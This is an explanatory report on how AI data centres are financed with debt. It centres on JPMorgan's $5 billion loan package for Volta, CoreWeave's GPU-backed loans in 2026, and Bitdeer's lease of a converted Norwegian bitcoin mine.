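# JPMorgan's $5 Billion Loan Package for Volta's AI Data Centres

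## How AI data centres are built with borrowed money

In late August 2026, JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, began asking other lenders to put money into a $5 billion debt package for Volta Infra Holdings, a seven-month-old company. The money was to pay for AI data centres, starting with a site in Norway. The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (2026) reported the news on 27 August, citing people familiar with the financing. Both companies declined to comment. JPMorgan was arranging the package as lead bank. A lead bank designs the loan, looks for investors and collects a fee, but it may lend only some of the money itself, or very little.

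Borrowing on this scale is fairly new to the industry. Technology giants such as Google and Meta paid for most of the early AI data centres themselves. Joshua and Fishlow (2025) reported in *Credit fuels the AI boom — and fears of a bubble* that, by the summer of 2025, more and more of the money was coming from bond investors and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies without a bank in between. A year later, The Next Web put borrowing for data centres and AI since the start of 2025 at roughly $600 billion. Much of that debt is unremarkable, because a giant with large profits from advertising or software can repay its lenders even if its data centres earn less than expected. Volta had no such profits, so its lenders would need other security.

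### Who takes part, and who pays whom

Volta is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips in data centres, unlike large general cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A neocloud can start out owning very little. It uses mostly borrowed money to rent a building from one company and buy chips from another, then sells the use of those chips to a third.

| Party | In Volta's project | What it provides | What it receives |
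|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner | A building with a power supply | Rent |
| Neocloud | Volta | The chips, installed and running | The customer's fees |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Chips and the systems around them | The purchase price |
| Customer | Anthropic, an AI developer | Fees under a six-year contract | Computing capacity |
| Equity investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Altimeter, Nvidia, Michael Dell | Cash in return for shares | Whatever remains after all other payments |
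| Lenders | The banks and funds that buy the loan | Most of the purchase money | Interest, and their money back |

Nvidia appears twice, as a supplier and as a shareholder.

Such a project must buy expensive chips before they earn anything. In an invented example, a project needs $1 billion for chips. The owners put in $150 million and lenders supply $850 million at 9 per cent interest, with the principal repaid in five equal yearly instalments. A customer signs a five-year contract for $350 million a year. The project first pays $80 million a year for rent, electricity and staff, leaving $270 million. It then pays the lenders, who in the first year receive $170 million of principal and $76.5 million of interest, leaving about $24 million for the owners. By the fifth year the interest has fallen and the owners' share has risen to about $85 million. Over the five years the owners receive about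 $270 million on their $150 million, and they still have the chips, whatever those are worth by then.

Borrowing makes that return possible, since the owners could not have bought the chips with their own $150 million. It also leaves them a thin margin, because if the customer paid 10% less in the first year, the project would fall short of what it owed its lenders.

### Why the borrower is often a subsidiary

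A bank lending to an established company studies years of accounts. A company founded a few months ago has no useful accounts, so lenders judge whether the chips it rents to a particular customer will earn enough to repay the loan. To keep those earnings separate from the rest of its business, the neocloud commonly sets up a subsidiary that buys the chips, collects the customer's payments and does the borrowing. This subsidiary is called a special-purpose vehicle or project company, and similar ones are commonly used in project lending for power stations and gas terminals. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes how data-centre lenders combine methods from project and property lending. Project lenders usually set financial tests that the borrower must keep passing. Property lenders often take a "sweep", a right to spare cash before the owners can have it.

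The result is a GPU-backed loan, which pays for AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) and is secured by those chips and the customer contract. Lockwood explains that CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, borrows to buy the chips a particular customer needs, then uses the customer's payments to repay the debt in full by the end of the contract. It draws the money in stages as building progresses, so it does not pay interest on cash it cannot yet use. For one such loan in May 2026, the borrower was a subsidiary called CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, according to a company filing on Boardroom Alpha. One bank acted as collateral agent, holding the security for all the lenders, and a related bank acted as depository for the project's cash.

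The separation limits both groups of creditors. The parent company's creditors can claim value from the chips only after the project's lenders have been repaid. The project's lenders usually cannot pursue the parent for a shortfall unless it has guaranteed the debt.

A borrower defaults when it misses a payment of interest or principal. Even if it makes every payment, it can commit a technical default by failing one of the loan's financial tests or not delivering its accounts. PitchBook's *Leveraged loan glossary* notes that the borrower often has a set period, such as 30 days, to fix a default. After that, the lenders may demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and, if they aren't repaid, claim the assets that secure it. In a chip loan, these are normally the chips, the right to the customer's payments, the cash in the project's accounts and the shares in the subsidiary. The shares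 may be the most useful, because they give lenders control of a working business with its chips still installed and perhaps a customer still paying. Lenders would probably recover much less by unplugging the chips, shipping them and selling them second-hand.

The lenders cannot seize a building that belongs to a landlord, and they need that landlord to keep the power on. PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer*, a guide from a financial data company, warns that pledged shares can also become worthless if a bankruptcy court treats the parent and subsidiary as a single company. The lenders then have no better claim than creditors without security. This happened to some lenders to American retailers in the early 1990s.

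The larger worry with chips is that they lose value as they age. Suppose the customer in the invented project stops paying after three years. The project still owes $340 million, and how much the lenders recover depends on how much someone will pay to buy or rent three-year-old chips. A loan that runs no longer than its customer contract avoids most of this risk as long as the customer pays. Lenders do not always insist on this. CoreWeave has raised a loan of about five years against contracts averaging about three years, so its lenders are relying on renewals.

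### How a bank sells a loan to other lenders

Few lenders want to risk billions of dollars on one borrower, so large loans are often syndicated, which means that a bank called the arranger oversees the sale of parts of the loan to many lenders. According to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025), four banks brought in others until about 20 were providing a loan of roughly $18 billion for a New Mexico data-centre campus tied to the software company Oracle, and the group then set out to sell the debt to other investors. Volta's loans were term loans, the type most often syndicated, in which the borrower repays a fixed sum by a set date.

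According to PitchBook's *Leveraged Loan Primer*, the arranger usually starts by sounding out a few investors informally. It then prepares a confidential memorandum with the proposed terms, a description of the business and a financial forecast, and offers the loan at a range of prices known as price talk. Investors reply with orders that depend on the price. In an example from an older edition of the primer, one investor might order $25 million of a loan that pays 2.75 percentage points above the benchmark rate, but only $15 million if it pays 2.5. The arranger adds up the orders and sets a final price.

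Until 1998, a loan's opening price was nearly always its final one. Russia's debt crisis that year left arrangers trying to sell loans at prices that investors would no longer accept, so they began adding "price flex" clauses to their agreements, which let them change the terms during the sale, often within limits agreed beforehand. Arrangers have since used these clauses to lower the borrower's cost when demand is strong and raise it when demand is weak.

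The borrower's risk from a shortage of investor orders depends on what the banks have promised. For example, a company might need $1 billion but receive only $500 million in orders at the opening price.

If the banks have underwritten the loan, they guaranteed the full $1 billion before the sale began. They first use price flex, at the borrower's expense, to attract more investors. If that brings in nobody new, the borrower still receives its $1 billion on closing day, half from investors and half from the banks, which now hold $500 million of a loan they meant to sell. They can keep it and lend less to others, or sell it later at whatever price they can get. If their fee was 2 per cent, or $20 million, and they later sell their half at 94 cents on the dollar, they lose $30 million on the sale and $10 million overall.

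In 2008 the banks arranging loans for the buyout of Harrah's Entertainment, a casino company, had to take on $14 billion of very risky debt because they could not find enough investors, according to VoxEU's *From credit risk to pipeline risk*. In the research behind that article, *Pipeline Risk in Leveraged Loan Syndication*, Bruche, Malherbe and Meisenzahl (2017) found that arrangers end up keeping larger shares of loans for which investors will pay less than expected. Banks charge for this risk. PitchBook puts the arranger's fee on risky loans at 1 to 5 per cent of the loan, depending partly on whether the banks underwrite it, and the American bank PNC tells customers in *When Is a Syndicated Loan Right for Your Commercial Real Estate Business* that the fee rises with the risk.

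In a best-efforts sale, the banks look for investors but do not promise the money. If orders reach only $500 million, they again offer a higher return, and they may add protections for lenders or ask the company's owners to put in more cash. They can also shrink the loan, so the project buys fewer chips. If none of this works, the loan does not close and the borrower gets nothing. The banks lose a fee and some months of work, but the borrower may lose far more, especially if it has already signed a lease and promised a customer computing capacity it cannot install.

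Banks have traditionally reserved best-efforts sales for riskier borrowers and complicated deals. Price flex has made underwriting safer than it was in the 1990s, so a bank that still declines to underwrite probably doubts it can find buyers at any price the borrower could afford.

### Ratings and letters of credit

Many investors rely on credit ratings, which are published opinions from agencies such as S&P and Moody's on how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC, with pluses and minuses for the steps between. The most important division is between investment grade, which is BBB− and above, and speculative grade, which is BB+ and below. Investors call speculative-grade bonds "junk" and speculative-grade loans "leveraged". Moody's divides its scale at the same point but uses Baa3 for BBB− and Ba1 for BB+.

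An agency can rate a loan separately from the company behind it, which has mattered a good deal for neoclouds. In March 2026 Moody's rated a CoreWeave loan A3, well inside investment grade, although the company's ordinary bonds were junk. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) calls it the first investment-grade financing secured by computing equipment and a customer contract.

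A loan may also have no rating, which is awkward for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), the investors that buy most leveraged loans. CLOs are funds that hold a pool of loans and pay for it largely by issuing their own debt. Their rules usually include a test of the ratings in the pool. When Volta's loans came to market without any rating, CLO managers objected at once, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors* (2026).

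Landlords also take on credit risk, because a new company may not be able to pay rent for the whole of a long lease. They usually deal with this through a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the landlord if the tenant does not. To protect itself, the bank may require a young tenant to deposit as much cash as the bank has promised. A tenant without that much cash has to borrow it, and so pays interest on money it cannot spend. If the tenant stops paying rent, the landlord claims from the bank, the bank keeps the deposit, and whoever lent the deposit loses most of their security.

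### What a yield figure means

The Business Times put the yield on Volta's loans above 11 per cent. This yield is the investor's yearly return, and it has three parts. The first is a benchmark rate, usually the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) for dollar loans, which tracks the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. The loan's interest rate rises and falls with it. The second is the spread, a margin the borrower pays above SOFR. Lenders quote it in percentage points or in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so "SOFR plus 500" means SOFR plus 5 percentage points. The third is the issue discount. Investors may pay only $98 for each $100 of the loan, but the borrower must pay interest on the full $100 and repay all of it.

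The discount comes once and the interest every year, so investors need a way to add them together. They spread the discount over the time for which they expect the loan to last:

**yield ≈ benchmark rate + spread + (100 − price) ÷ 4**

The four-year figure is a convention. DLA Piper's *Understanding the impact of MOICs on MFN provisions in private credit transactions* (2025) includes sample contract wording that converts a discount into interest on "an assumed four year average life". Moudgil and Potter, in *Private Credit Deep Dives MFN United States*, say the general practice is four years in the United States and three in Europe. A loan that runs for six or seven years can have a shorter average life because borrowers often repay early and many loans are repaid in instalments. For example, a loan repaid in six equal yearly instalments has an average life of three and a half years.

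On a hypothetical $100 million loan with SOFR at 4 per cent, a spread of 5 points and a price of 98, the borrower receives $98 million and pays $9 million in interest in the first year. With the discount spread over four years, the yield is 4 + 5 + (100 − 98) ÷ 4, or 9.5 per cent. If investors hold back and the arranger cuts the price to 96, the yield rises to 10 per cent, as it would with an extra half-point of spread. The wider spread would increase the borrower's interest payments every year, while the lower price gives it $2 million less on the first day.

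The rule slightly understates the return on the loan at 98. With interest paid once a year and the whole sum due after four years, an exact calculation gives about 9.6 per cent, because the investor earns $9 a year on $98 rather than $100. The repayment date makes a bigger difference. If the borrower repays after one year, the investor collects the entire discount in that year and earns about 11.2 per cent. If the loan lasts six years, the discount adds only about a third of a percentage point a year. All these figures assume that the borrower pays everything it owes.

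## March to August 2026: the rising price of loans secured on AI chips

CoreWeave took out three large GPU-backed loans between March and August 2026. Its spread over SOFR rose from 2.25 percentage points on the first to 4.50 on the second and 5.50 on the third. The loans differed in who had promised to rent the chips, what lenders could claim if those customers stopped paying, and how much other AI debt was on sale that month.

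In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion at SOFR plus 4.00 percentage points, which gives a rough baseline for 2026 prices. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* reports that the money went on equipment for a long-term contract with OpenAI, a large but young customer with heavy costs.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Ratings | A3 / A (low) | Ba2 / BB+ | Ba2 / BB+ |
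| Customers | Meta | Two large companies below investment grade | A mix of AI, financial and technology companies |
| Length of customer contracts | At least as long as the loan | At least as long as the loan | About three years, against a five-year loan |
| CoreWeave's own guarantee | Only for specified "bad acts" | Full | Full |
| Minimum debt-service cover | 1.15 times | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
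| Spread first discussed | Not published | About 5.00 points | 4.25 to 4.50 points |
| Final spread | 2.25 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
| Price per $100 | Not published | Not published | $97, first marketed at $99 |

### Meta's contract and the March loan

The March loan was cheap because Meta was the customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts behind it at $19 billion or more, over twice the size of the loan. Meta has an investment-grade rating and very large advertising profits, so lenders had little reason to fear that it would stop paying. Lenders could choose between the floating rate and a fixed rate of about 5.9 per cent. Blackstone's credit business made the anchor commitment, and orders exceeded the amount on offer. CoreWeave could borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the last $1 billion only as the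 new equipment reached steady operation.

CoreWeave's own credit was much weaker. In April it sold more of its 9.75 per cent unsecured notes, which are not backed by chips or a customer contract, according to a filing on Boardroom Alpha. Compared with a rate of 5.9 per cent, that adds more than $38 million a year in interest on every $1 billion borrowed. Meta's name still had much the same effect in November, when *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) described banks preparing another such loan.

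In March, lenders required only a limited guarantee from the parent company, CoreWeave. In its filing with the US securities regulator, CoreWeave (2026) disclosed that the guarantee covered only specified "bad acts", a term that in project lending usually means acts such as fraud or misuse of the project's cash. If Meta stopped paying, the lenders could take the chips and the subsidiary but could not pursue CoreWeave for any remaining debt.

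The same filing set a minimum debt-service coverage ratio of 1.15. This means that for every $100 of interest and principal a project owes in a given period, it must have $115 left from that period after paying its running costs.

A higher minimum ratio forces the owners to put in more of their own money. The invented project in the previous section had $270 million left after running costs in its first year and owed its lenders $246.5 million, a ratio of about 1.10. It would have failed even the March test. To pass at 1.15, with the same interest rate and repayment schedule, it could borrow only about $810 million instead of $850 million, and its owners would have to put in $190 million instead of $150 million. At 1.35, the ratio CoreWeave's later lenders demanded, the loan would shrink to about $690 million and the owners would need $310 million, roughly double the original $150 million.

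### Two weaker customers in May

CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan in May paid for equipment for two large customers. CoreWeave did not name them but said neither had an investment-grade rating. Moody's rated the loan two steps below investment grade and Fitch one step below. Friedman points out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the same two lead banks, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG, had used the same kind of structure in March, but the spreads on the two deals were 2.25 percentage points apart. On $1 billion of debt, that difference costs the borrower $22.5 million a year.

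The May lenders had more protection on paper, yet they charged twice the March spread. According to CoreWeave's filing (2026), the parent guaranteed the whole debt unconditionally, and the subsidiary had to keep its coverage ratio at 1.35 or higher once it had finished drawing the money. But CoreWeave was itself paying nearly 10 per cent to borrow without security, and its guarantee would probably be worth least when lenders needed it, because a slump that ruined two large AI customers would also hurt CoreWeave's other business.

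Even so, investors ordered more than the $3.1 billion on offer, and the banks cut the spread by half a point during the sale. CoreWeave paid only half a point more than it had on the loan for the OpenAI contract ten months earlier. CoreWeave (2026) described the new loan as the first of its kind to go through a public syndication, which also let investors trade their pieces afterwards.

Investors were still keen in June. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reported that Applied Digital, a data-centre developer, had sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds to pay for a site leased to CoreWeave. The rate was 7 per cent, down from a comparable 10 per cent in November. The bonds financed a data centre and relied on its rent, so ageing chips posed less risk to them, but they still depended on CoreWeave to pay that rent.

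### The August loan meets a worse market

On 16 July JPMorgan and MUFG began selling a $2.6 billion loan for CoreWeave. They initially offered it at a spread of 4.25 to 4.50 percentage points and a price of 99 cents on the dollar, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*. Those terms were no more expensive for CoreWeave than the May loan's, although the customer contracts were shorter.

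CoreWeave (2026) named only the customers' industries. The Energy Mag, citing Bloomberg, reports that the customers included Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading. It also reports, from the same source, that they had signed take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Income was therefore fairly secure for about the first three years, then depended on renewals. CoreWeave justified the arrangement by arguing that customers pay higher prices for shorter commitments.

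The lenders had some protection if a contract was not renewed. According to *CoreWeave杠杆贷款成本飙升 每年多付3000万利息* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, CoreWeave agreed to cover shortfalls in the project's cash flow, and the loan's principal would be fully repaid by the end of its term. If the subsidiary repaid in equal yearly instalments, it would still owe about $1 billion of the $2.6 billion when an average contract ended. The lenders would then be relying on second-hand chips and CoreWeave's guarantee to recover that $1 billion.

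Investors did not like the opening terms. In Brumby and Schatzberg's *CoreWeave Gets Caught in an AI Implosion; FOMC's Decision Unleashes Steeper Curve*, the credit-research firm Octus says the loan had struggled since its launch, partly because the customers included unrated start-ups. Then, in the last week of July, a hedge fund called Situational Awareness collapsed. It had borrowed to make concentrated bets on companies supplying the AI build-out, including CoreWeave. CoreWeave's shares closed at $60.82 on 29 July, down from a 52-week high of $153.20. The day before, South Korea's main share index, which is heavily weighted towards memory-chip makers, had fallen almost 11 per cent.

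The banks then used price flex to raise the spread to 5.50 points and cut the price to 97 cents on the dollar, though Octus gave a range of 96 to 97 while the sale was still open. Orders jumped to about $9 billion, roughly three and a half times the size of the loan, which closed on 10 August.

With the discount spread over four years, the opening terms would have paid investors 4.50 to 4.75 percentage points above SOFR. The final terms paid them 6.25 points above it, at least 1.5 points more. iTiger's *Escalating Capital Costs in the AI Arms Race* cites a Bloomberg calculation that the wider spread would cost CoreWeave about $30 million a year. That figure excludes the effect of the lower price, since selling $2.6 billion of debt at 97 cents on the dollar instead of 99 raises $52 million less up front.

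### How much of the increase came from the shorter contracts

The August loan cost a full point more than the May loan, although their ratings were identical. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) attributes the difference to the debt running two years longer than the contracts. According to the newsletter, everything else the company had disclosed should have made the August loan cheaper, since it was slightly shorter and drew on a wider range of customers. The newsletter calls the extra point the first visible market price for what chips will be worth once their original contracts expire.

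The gap does not seem to be the whole explanation. The banks knew about it when they offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.50 points, so they evidently thought investors would accept it without extra interest, though they may have misjudged that. But investors were also turning against debt that had nothing to do with short chip contracts. Less than a week before the launch, Galaxy Digital sold $3.5 billion of bonds at 10 per cent for a data centre wholly leased to CoreWeave, according to Octus. Applied Digital had paid 7 per cent in June for debt that also relied on CoreWeave's rent. The two landlords and their sites differ, and Galaxy's bond was more than twice as large, but these differences seem unlikely to explain all of a three-point rise in about five weeks.

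Galaxy's sale also came before the hedge fund collapsed, so the fund cannot have caused all the trouble. The shorter contracts probably raised CoreWeave's borrowing cost, and a worse market probably raised it more. Comparing these two loans can't show accurately how much of the point came from each, because the contracts and the market changed together.

### Borrowers with a stronger company behind them

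Other neoclouds obtained investment-grade ratings by finding a stronger company to back their payments. Lambda, a privately held neocloud, raised $926 million through a term loan B, the type of loan that banks usually sell to investment funds. *Lambda $926 million senior secured term loan B facility*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Lambda, says the chips would serve a single investment-grade customer, without naming it. Davis Polk calls this the first investment-grade loan of its type for a private neocloud.

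Nscale, another private neocloud, closed two investment-grade loans worth up to $3.05 billion in total. The larger, of up to $1.85 billion, pays for Nvidia systems at a Texas site. The project is much like Volta's, since Nscale leases the site from a bitcoin miner, Ionic Digital, and has promised the computing capacity to one large customer, in this case Microsoft. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* also describes an unusual arrangement in which Nvidia guaranteed Ionic up to $860.3 million of rent over the first five years of the ten-and-a-half-year lease, and Nscale's parent company guaranteed the later payments. Ionic expects about $1.95 billion from the whole lease.

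Nvidia's guarantee went to the landlord, but it should also help the lenders, because a landlord who has been paid has no reason to evict the tenant. Nscale's second loan, $1.2 billion for a site in North Carolina, is harder to explain because Nscale identified no main customer for it, although the rating suggests that the agency saw a contract or guarantee the public did not. Neither Nscale nor Davis Polk published an interest rate, so these loans show that a strong backer can secure a good rating, but not how much money it saves.

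In a much larger deal, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to buy tensor processing units (TPUs) that Anthropic wanted. Google develops these AI chips with the chipmaker Broadcom. According to The Paypers, which drew on the Financial Times, an Apollo business called Atlas SP Partners formed a special-purpose vehicle to raise the money, and lease agreements for the chips support the debt.

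Anthropic's lease payments would ordinarily cover what the vehicle owes its lenders. If Anthropic pays too little, Broadcom must make up the missing interest on the two safer layers of debt. The Paypers describes this promise as covering interest only, so even the safer lenders would still depend on Anthropic's lease and the value of the chips for their principal. The $4.5 billion of junior debt beneath them would normally take losses first.

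Banks bought about $6 billion of the safest notes at one percentage point above US Treasuries. Investors in asset-backed debt took $24 billion at a yield of 5.75 per cent, slightly below the fixed rate that CoreWeave had paid on its loan for Meta. The $4.5 billion of junior debt, which Broadcom's promise did not cover, paid 8.5 per cent. Investors bought it at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which by the four-year rule is a yield of about 8.75 to 9 per cent.

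Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap of about three percentage points, because junior lenders always charge more for being repaid after senior lenders. Still, each percentage point on $24 billion comes to $240 million a year. Broadcom produces the chips, so it gains a sale by using its own credit to back the buyer's borrowing. Its chief executive has described the deal as the first of several.

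The price of the junior debt is also the closest public guide to the cost of borrowing against Anthropic's payments alone. Investors set that price without seeing the company's accounts early, as Anthropic was withholding them ahead of its planned stock-market listing. Volta, which had the same customer but lacked Broadcom's involvement, would have to offer more than 11 per cent in October.

### Banks look for buyers

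By August banks were trying to sell large amounts of data-centre debt. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid relaying Financial Times reporting, describes a plan by banks led by Morgan Stanley to sell $15 billion of debt tied to a campus in Hubbard, Texas, that the developer Nexus Data Centers was building for Anthropic. Most of the package was a $14 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term debt. The banks planned to refinance it in the bond market as soon as the developer had drawn the money.

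Google was expected to guarantee Anthropic's rent and power payments there, in exchange for a stake of about 20 per cent. Bankers still expected the bonds to be rated junk, because the guarantee would begin only when the data centre was finished. Until then, bondholders would bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. The timing of such a guarantee matters to any lender to a site that has yet to open.

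Banks routinely sell on bridge loans, so the Texas plan alone is weak evidence that they no longer wanted to hold AI debt. A stronger sign is that banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on several data-centre projects linked to Oracle, according to the same article. They had presumably hoped to sell some of it sooner. A bank already holding unsold debt has a good reason to arrange a new AI loan without promising to hold any of it.

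JPMorgan's own analysts were more optimistic. *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026), published by the news agency ANI on 6 August, summarised a report in which they estimated that the largest technology companies could together issue about $1.7 trillion more high-grade debt before investors worried about owning too much from the same few companies. The analysts acknowledged that prices of AI-related bonds had fallen sharply in recent weeks and that buyers were getting tougher about price and terms. They attributed this to how quickly new debt was being issued, and said that insurers, who buy much of it, had not reached their limits.

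The CoreWeave sale fits that account well, since $9 billion of orders appeared once the loan paid enough. One reason for caution about the estimate is that JPMorgan earns fees from arranging such debt, including the CoreWeave loan. A larger problem for a company like Volta is that the estimate covers borrowers such as Google and Meta. A neocloud can reach investors who want high-grade debt if one of those companies signs its customer contract or guarantees its payments, as Meta's contract did for CoreWeave. Otherwise it has to sell to investors who buy risky loans, and they may have plenty of safer AI debt to choose from if the tech giants borrow another $1.7 trillion.

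JPMorgan counted 31 issuers of AI and data-centre debt, with more than $576 billion of bonds outstanding but only a little over $5 billion of riskier leveraged loans. CoreWeave's May and August loans total $5.7 billion, so they probably made up nearly all of those leveraged loans. Volta's $5 billion package would nearly double the amount outstanding.

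## March to August 2026: a Norwegian bitcoin mine becomes a leased AI data centre

The first site Volta planned to equip is in Tydal, a municipality in central Norway about 25 kilometres from the Swedish border, according to Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026). Bitdeer, a Singapore company that earns most of its revenue from mining bitcoin, owns the site through its subsidiary Tydal Data Center. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers around the clock to earn new coins, so they look for cheap electricity and large grid connections. AI companies want the same connections and will pay much more for them.

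Tydal was a fairly new mine. Bitdeer (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had finished connecting the site's power supply. Less than six months later it hired a builder to turn the mine into an AI data centre.

### Why a miner would rather be a landlord

In the second quarter of 2026, Bitdeer's own mining machines brought in $168.4 million. Electricity costs equalled half of that, and depreciation, mainly of the machines, equalled nearly all the rest. Bitdeer (2026) reported a small loss on this business even before head-office costs. Its figures imply that mining brought in about $87 for each megawatt-hour of electricity used, and that the electricity cost about $44. Volta's rent would start at about $200 for each megawatt-hour its halls could use, and Volta would also pay for the electricity. Bitdeer would have to convert the building first, but Volta would buy the chips.

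The rent would also stay the same if the price of bitcoin fell.

On 30 March 2026, Bitdeer (2026) announced that its subsidiary had hired Data Center Installations (DCI), a Norwegian contractor, to design and carry out the conversion for an undisclosed price. DCI was to follow Nvidia's reference design, a blueprint for buildings that house Nvidia's systems, and prepare the site for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of AI systems. When Bitdeer announced Volta's lease in August, it promised "leading-edge" Nvidia chips without naming the generation.

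The site runs on local hydropower and has two connections to the grid. The second connection probably matters more to an AI customer than to a bitcoin miner, because a power cut of a few hours loses the miner only a few hours' income but could interrupt a long training run or a service with millions of users. The data centre is also meant to send its waste heat to a neighbouring property for food production.

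### The 180, 133 and 121 megawatt figures

Reports give three different figures for Tydal's size. The whole campus will have 180 megawatts (MW) of gross capacity, which includes power for cooling and other overheads. Volta leased four data halls with 133 MW of gross capacity, enough to supply 121 MW to the computers. Bitdeer kept the remaining 47 MW for its own AI cloud business or another tenant.

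| Part of the campus | Gross capacity | IT capacity | Target date | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 66.5 MW | About 60.5 MW | 31 December 2026 | Volta |
| Phase 2 | 66.5 MW | About 60.5 MW | 31 March 2027 | Volta |
| Phase 3 | 47 MW | Not published | Second half of 2027 | Bitdeer or another tenant |

The site's expected power usage effectiveness (PUE) is about 1.1 (133 divided by 121). PUE is the ratio of all the power a data centre draws to the power its computers use, so cooling and other overheads would add only about 10 watts to every 100 watts of computing.

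Volta's rent is based on 121 MW of IT capacity. It averages $202 a month per kilowatt, which comes to about $293 million a year, or $4.7 billion over 16 years. Dividing that total by the whole campus's 180 MW would give only $136 a month per kilowatt, understating the price by about a third.

In March, Bitdeer expected DCI to finish all 180 MW as early as December 2026. By August, only the first 66.5 MW, a little over a third of the campus, was due by the end of the year.

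### A lease signed before it could take effect

Bitdeer (2026) announced on 29 June that it had signed a lease for Tydal, but did not name the tenant or disclose the rent. The lease was not yet in force because it depended on conditions outside Bitdeer's control, including the tenant completing its own arrangements with customers and suppliers. Bitdeer warned that these conditions might never be met. Its shares fell about 7 per cent that day, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026).

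The conditional lease let Volta secure the building while it finished its other contracts. Customers are unlikely to commit billions of dollars to a neocloud that has no building, but it would be reckless for the company to take on 16 years of rent before it has a customer.

On 4 August, Bitdeer (2026) named Volta and published the main terms. It had promised to do so once the lease took effect, which suggests that Volta had completed the outstanding arrangements. Bitdeer's shares rose 23 per cent before the market opened, but the gain had shrunk to 8 per cent by mid-morning.

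The tenant, a Volta subsidiary called Volta Tydal AS, pays a base rent and a service fee, which both rise by 3 per cent a year, and reimburses Bitdeer for electricity at cost. Bitdeer calls this a "modified gross" lease. Under a gross lease, the landlord pays a building's running costs out of the rent. Here Bitdeer pays most of those costs, but Volta pays for electricity, which is by far the least predictable of them.

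Electricity to run Volta's halls at full power all year would cost about $51 million at $44 a megawatt-hour, Bitdeer's average across its mining operations in the second quarter. Norwegian prices may differ from that average, and Volta would pay for any increase unless its customer had agreed to.

Bitdeer expects to keep about 90 per cent of the rent and service fees after property running costs, taxes and insurance. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark Equity Research, estimated that this would leave it about $264 million in an average year, before head-office costs and interest on its debt.

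### What Volta would pay each year

Bitdeer published the total and the average but not the rent for each year. The yearly rents can be worked out from the 3 per cent increases. If the first year's rent is R, the second year's is 1.03R, the third year's is 1.03²R, and so on. The total for 16 years is:

**R × (1.03¹⁶ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 20.16R**

Setting that equal to $4.7 billion gives a first-year rent of about $233 million, including the service fee but not electricity.

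| Lease year | Rent and service fee for the year | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $233 million | $0.23 billion |
| 5 | $262 million | $1.24 billion |
| 10 | $304 million | $2.67 billion |
| 16 | $363 million | $4.70 billion |
| 24, if Volta extends | $460 million | $8.03 billion |

The opening rate is therefore about $161 a month for each kilowatt, below the advertised average of $202. In the schedule, all 121 MW start together. If Bitdeer hands over the two phases on time and rent begins at each handover, Volta would pay only about $204 million in 2027, because it would have half the space for the first three months.

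Volta can extend the lease by eight years, which Bitdeer says would bring the total to about $8.0 billion. Continuing the 3 per cent increases through those years gives almost exactly that sum, so the rent does not appear to reset to market rates on extension. Volta could therefore keep the agreed price if rents elsewhere had risen faster, or otherwise leave.

Volta may also end the lease without paying a fee at the end of year ten. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* notes that the $4.7 billion figure assumes both sides perform the whole contract. Palmer put the firm commitment at about $2.7 billion, which matches the ten-year total in the table. Ten years at the average rent would come to more than $2.9 billion, but the higher rents come later in the lease.

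The exit right puts about 43 per cent of the advertised contract value in doubt. Conceding it probably cost Bitdeer less than that, because rent due in the 2030s and 2040s is worth less today. At an illustrative discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the whole lease is worth about $2.2 billion today, and its last six years account for only about a quarter of that. But Bitdeer bears the risk that the building will be out of date in 2037 and hard to let again for a similar rent.

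### Why Bitdeer wanted $1.3 billion in letters of credit

Volta Tydal AS had no payment history, and its parent was only a few months old. Anthropic could easily afford the rent, but it would owe Bitdeer nothing because it would be buying computing from Volta. Bitdeer therefore wanted a bank to back the rent, and it expected affiliates of JPMorgan and a second, unnamed global bank to arrange letters of credit totalling about $1.3 billion.

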